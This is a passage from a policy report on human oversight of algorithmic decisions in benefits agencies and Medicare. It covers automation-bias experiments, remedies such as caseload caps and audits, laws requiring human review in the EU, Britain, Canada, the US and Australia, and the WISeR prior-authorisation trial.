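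The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this reluctance to use helpful advice *algorithm aversion*.

The generic AI still changed the outcome. The professionals somewhat favoured women when they worked without AI, but favoured men when they used the generic AI. It also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. A tool can therefore affect a whole group even if reviewers often reject its advice. The professionals could object to the generic AI's priorities, but they had no information about the applicants beyond the facts it used, such as age, income and an interview score.

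Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people gave the algorithm no more weight than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants also showed *selective adherence* by being more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

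The third experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal and involved 1,345 civil servants. They showed neither bias, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as people forget the scandal.

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the advice that agreed with their professional intuition. This tendency could protect people from a bad recommendation, but it also means that a sound recommendation would do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

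*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. If the advice was wrong in a quarter of trials, for example, the public followed it in 36% of those trials.

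### Why the results conflict

The experiments partly disagree because they measured different things. The mammogram study measured how much reviewers' accuracy fell when the machine was wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trusted a machine more than a human expert, so someone who trusted both equally, even if too much, would have shown no automation bias in their test.

The tasks also differed in how easily people could tell that the advice was wrong. Participants in the teacher experiments had conflicting evidence in front of them, while the radiologists had to rely on their own reading of a difficult image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This fits the Allegheny evidence, where screeners had the caller's account and the correct records. Wrong advice probably does the most harm when reviewers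 cannot check it quickly.

### Time pressure, stakes and explanations

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is one of the few recent experiments to vary time pressure directly. It measured how far 28 participants assessing pathology images moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the AI's answer. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017). At those averages, if a pathologist first estimated that 20% of a sample was tumour and the AI estimated 40%, the pathologist's final answer would be 29.6% without time pressure and 30.8% with it. This difference is modest, and it does harm only if the AI's estimate is further from the truth than the pathologist's.

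More time can also make people more likely to defer to the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, summarises earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated for longer but were, if anything, more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. That difference was only a trend, so the finding needs to be replicated.

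*Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. This need not contradict *Raising the Stakes*, because having to explain a decision gives officials a reason to look for evidence, while fear of blame can encourage them to agree with the machine.

Extra time does little to help reviewers when the evidence they need is missing. Suppose they could recognise 70% of wrong flags only from a document that is not in the file. They could then detect at most 30% of wrong flags, however long they spent reading. To detect more, they would have to obtain the document, for example by phoning the claimant. South Africa's appeal tribunal is in this position.

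Explanations do not reliably make up for this. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the 457 clinicians from wrong advice, and explanations had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so a manager who judged the display by speed or staff opinion would have overrated it.

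*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from such explanations in an experiment with simulated parole decisions. Perhaps explanations help more when they warn people about a specific fault in the tool. The study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which has the same weakness as judging reviewers by their override rate.

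### From the experiment to the office

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. A participant in an online experiment typically decides a few invented cases in one sitting, with no queue, no manager and no claimant who will go without money. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adds that real oversight continues over repeated sessions, in which frustrations may build up. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that an experiment's design also affects a judge's tendency to follow a tool.

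These differences could make the problem look smaller or larger than it is. An experiment leaves out fatigue and fear of blame, but it also stops participants from phoning the claimant or asking a colleague. In the mammogram study, the advice was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Reviewers of a more accurate tool would meet errors less often, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare.

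The experiments are good evidence that trained people can follow wrong advice and that expertise only partly protects them, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in a benefits office. None measured officials' mistakes over weeks of heavier caseloads. An agency could run such a test by randomly varying daily caseloads between teams and having specialists recheck a sample of cases.

### Testing four remedies

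**Capped intake** should keep reviewers' workload manageable. Ten reviewers who need 30 minutes per flag would be at 80% utilisation with 96 flags a day, so an agency could set its limit there. HMRC restarted its travel-data checks with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, but it made several other changes at the same time, so the effect of the cap cannot be isolated. A cap also leaves some real errors unreviewed, and it protects people only if flags above the limit do not affect their payments.

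Agencies can instead hire more reviewers. DWP paid a contractor about £42 million to review nearly 155,000 Universal Credit claims, or roughly £270 each. The contractor's agents could not decide entitlement, so they had to hand cases that needed such a decision to DWP staff.

**Sampling audits** can show whether the decisions that reviewers accept are sound. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives a rule for deciding when a kind of task no longer needs review:

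clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

An agency that can accept errors in 2% of cases would need to audit about 150 randomly chosen cases without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. At 30 minutes each, the audits would take one person 12.5 days. The cases must be independent of each other, and the auditor must be able to recognise an error, which may require evidence that the first reviewer did not have. Agencies can also test reviewers by planting known errors, but the paper cites research showing that this can overstate how many natural errors reviewers detect.

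Recording the reviewer's judgement before showing the score has a sound rationale, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants made their own estimate first and still moved about halfway to the AI's answer. One study that *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* summarises compared advice given before and after a first decision. Under time pressure, people who got the advice first were faster and about as accurate. Asking for a judgement first may therefore take time without preventing many errors, but the record lets the agency see how often the score changed a correct judgement into a wrong one.

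For Universal Credit advances, DWP gives caseworkers a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, and never shows them the risk score. This keeps caseworkers from deferring to the score and lets DWP compare how often they find fraud in each group. An agency that hides the score can still show caseworkers why a request was flagged.

**Requiring equal paperwork for agreeing and disagreeing** would remove the incentive that Polish counsellors had to accept the computer's profile. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Research on accountability suggests that it could help, but it would also take reviewers' time. Suppose a written reason takes five minutes and ten reviewers agree with the tool on 114 of 120 flags a day. Explaining those 114 agreements would take 570 minutes, or 16% of the reviewers' combined working day, and they might soon start pasting in the same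 sentence. An agency could instead require reasons for a random tenth of agreements, which would take about an hour a day in total. It could test the rule by introducing it in half its teams and comparing how many errors each half catches.

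## Laws that require a human reviewer

Agencies can usually decide whether to cap caseloads or audit their reviewers, but many laws require them to have a reviewer. Green sorted the 41 policies in the survey by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that a person must keep some discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

### The EU's limits on automated decisions

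Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Benefits agencies mostly need the third exception, under which a parliament can authorise full automation if it also provides suitable safeguards.

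The article applies to fixed rules as well as learned models, so it would have covered fraud findings like the ones MiDAS made overnight. Its weakness is the word "solely", which, read literally, means the rule stops applying once a human has any part in the decision. Green argues that this encourages agencies to add a superficial sign-off.

Regulators have tried to close this gap through guidance. In 2018 a joint body of European data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". It said reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must weigh the tool's output alongside all other relevant information. Britain's ICO takes the same view. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which consulted on its own guidance in 2025, says time pressure can undermine a review.

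A court ruling then extended the rule to some scores that a human formally acts on. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German judges' statement that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's decision had counted, the woman would have had to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

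The judgment concerned a private company, but its reasoning could also apply to a public agency whose staff nearly always follow a tool. Polish job counsellors, for example, accepted more than 96% of the computer's profiles. A court could now treat such a profile as the decision, even though a counsellor formally made the choice. The court would need evidence beyond the acceptance rate, such as audits of accepted profiles.

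The EU is revising the GDPR. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped a European Commission proposal to weaken Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council's later *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text* (2026) would let an organisation automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it. This change would affect banks more than benefits offices. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position (Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*), so Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

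### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires companies that build these systems to design them so that people can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

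These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for benefits tools in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Tools already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that introduces a benefits tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

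The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations now have to take measures to help their employees understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

The Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Michigan's logic trees and Robodebt's income averaging would probably have fallen outside it.

### Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia

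Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, permits most solely automated decisions. An organisation that makes one must tell the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, and these can apply to decisions about disability benefits.

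A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". In HMRC's travel checks, staff stopped payments by hand but had little evidence to check. If a court found this kind of involvement meaningful, families in the same position today could not use the Act's safeguards and would have to rely on the ordinary appeal process.

Canada's directive on automated decisions ranks federal agencies' tools by likely impact. Under the 2021 version, which Green surveyed, agencies had to include points for human intervention in decisions with a high or very high impact, and a human had to make the final decision. Agencies also had to explain decisions to the people affected.

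The United States has no general law on human review, but older rules protect people on benefits. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, cites *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court ruling that the government must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, agencies must also verify a computer match and let the person respond before they act on it. Unlike most newer rules, the Act specifies the order of the steps. In Britain, that order made a great difference to families on Child Benefit. The article argues that the American protections are sound on paper but agencies almost never face enforcement unless somebody sues.

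In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum requiring federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and offer an appeal. The memorandum also let an agency's chief AI officer waive these requirements. The Contrarian reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit in April 2026 against a Colorado law guaranteeing notice, an explanation and human review of some automated decisions, and that the state severely weakened the law within weeks.

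Australia's reforms have so far concentrated on disclosure. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make and what personal information the programs use, but it does not require a human reviewer. Ministers still have not given aged care assessors the power to override the funding algorithm.

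The table compares these rules on four conditions that affect whether a review catches errors.

| Rule | Time per case | Reasons | Power to override | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No minimum | People can ask about the logic involved | Yes, according to regulators | Not required |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No minimum, but staff need "support" | Staff must be able to interpret the output | Yes | Not required |
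| Britain's 2025 Act | No minimum; the ICO wants manageable caseloads | Information about the decision | Human intervention on request | The ICO suggests tests |
| Canada's directive, 2021 version | No minimum | Explanation of the decision | A human makes high-impact decisions | Not required |
| US matching law, 1988 | No minimum | Notice of the findings | Staff must verify first | Not required |
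| Australia's 2024 amendment | None | General description only | None | None |

Legislators have understandably not set a minimum review time, because cases differ so much. But they could require agencies to measure and publish how long reviews take and how many planted errors reviewers catch, so that an agency could no longer meet its duty just by naming a reviewer.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

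Green thinks adding detail to these rules would not be enough. The first reason is that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm, so the power to override often fails to improve decisions. Experiments and the cases of Spain and Poland give this some support, although Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners are an exception.

The promise of human review can also make a doubtful tool acceptable even if nobody has shown that the reviewer corrects its mistakes. Green gives examples from two American states, where the supreme courts allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because the judges were free to decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court did so while acknowledging that the tool was imperfect. If a decision later turns out to be wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the person who signed it.

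Green therefore proposes that agencies justify a tool in two stages before using it for important decisions. First, the agency would have to explain in writing why the tool is suitable, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves staff decisions. The agency could not use a tool that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a reviewer. Second, the agency would have to publish this justification, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

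The British travel checks suggest that one approval would not be enough. HMRC moved the payroll check after its pilot and did not tell the board that approved the larger scheme. Under Green's proposal, an agency would need to justify the tool again after any such change.

Publishing a description of how a scheme works would also matter, because officials can mislead the people who approve it, as they did with Robodebt. If the government had published an honest description of Robodebt's income averaging, outside lawyers could have objected.

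One reply to Green is that human review remains necessary even if it catches few errors, because no rule or model can anticipate every case. The South African whose relatives sent money for a funeral needed someone who could recognise that the money was not income. Green cites the researcher Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. On this view, an agency owes people a decision about their own circumstances, even if another method would make fewer errors on average.

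Green accepts much of this and does not want to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms from government. Green disagrees mainly about what a reviewer's presence proves. The need for individual judgement is a good reason to employ reviewers who can hear the person and change the result, but it does not help justify a tool whose reviewers lack those powers.

### WISeR: a clinician behind every denial

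A new American programme combines a written requirement for human review with a financial incentive to refuse approval. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, used to pay for most treatments without approving them first. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired one technology company for each state.

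The trial covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. A doctor can either request approval before treatment or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company's software compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). This rule requires a licensed reviewer and gives that reviewer the final say, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case.

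CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves through denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that obtained internal records by suing CMS, found two safeguards. The companies get nothing for a denial that is reversed on appeal, and a low score for accuracy and speed reduces their pay, but only by 5% to 10%. Estimates of the companies' share of the savings differ. An earlier EFF statement gives a maximum of 20%, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme, gives 25%. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary had warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible.

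An invented example shows when these safeguards would work. Suppose each treatment costs $1,000, the company's share is 20%, and 80 requests deserve a denial. If the company denies only those, it earns:

80 × $200 = $16,000

Now suppose it also denies 20 justified requests, its pay falls by the full 10%, and five of those patients win on appeal:

95 × $200 × 0.9 = $17,100

The wrong denials have raised its income by $1,100. If 12 of the 20 patients had won their appeals, it would have earned $15,840 and lost money by denying them. Its incentive to be accurate therefore depends heavily on patients and doctors appealing, and many do not.

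### Denials and delays in 2026

The records EFF obtained show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. In Texas, doctors got approval on the first try for an estimated 62% of requests, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

Despite these numbers, the clinicians may have given each denial a real review. At 15 minutes each, 20,000 denials would take 5,000 hours, which the two companies could have covered with about ten clinicians working full time for three months. Some requests may also have lacked documents or deserved refusal. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that clinicians with heavy workloads will defer to the software. CMS could test this by publishing how long clinicians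 spend on each denial and how often they disagree with the software.

The evidence of delay is stronger. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found that they missed this target for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio reported patients crying in pain while waiting. In the program's first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct their problems, according to TechTarget's summary of the records. It later ordered Virtix to submit a correction plan because the company had missed its deadlines (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*).

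Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS a month before the launch that its software would not be ready. CMS refused to delay, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software worked fully. Approving by default protected patients from wrong denials, but they still faced long waits.

No total number of reversals appears to be public, so nobody outside the programme can calculate how many denials were wrong. Individual accounts suggest that corrections can be slow. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a denial and another four for the approval that replaced it, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), doctors said that appeals can take weeks.

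The programme has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall also includes treatments that doctors never requested, so an audit of denials alone would miss some of the effect.

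### The agency's defence

Abe Sutton, the official in charge of the trial, says it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026)). CMS has good reason to look for waste, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years and its inspector general warned of fraud. The trial excludes emergencies and leaves the coverage rules unchanged. CMS has also promised to penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

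The fraud argument is much stronger for some services than for others. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the covered services in 2024, according to Financial Express's *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, but many of the patients' complaints concern pain injections. CMS could have started with skin substitutes alone, which would have given clinicians fewer requests to review.

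CMS has planned one measure that would reduce the workload. Starting in Washington in July 2026, doctors and clinics that submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% approved can become exempt from review. But a company's wrong denials would also count against them. A clinic with ten requests that each had a 62% chance of approval, as in the early Texas figures, would reach 90% about 6% of the time.

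In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the WISeR trial counts as a rule that Congress can overturn, and Democrats introduced resolutions to do so, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). Both chambers and the president would have to agree. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the trial. Some of these would need answers much faster than the 72-hour limit that the companies have already struggled to meet.
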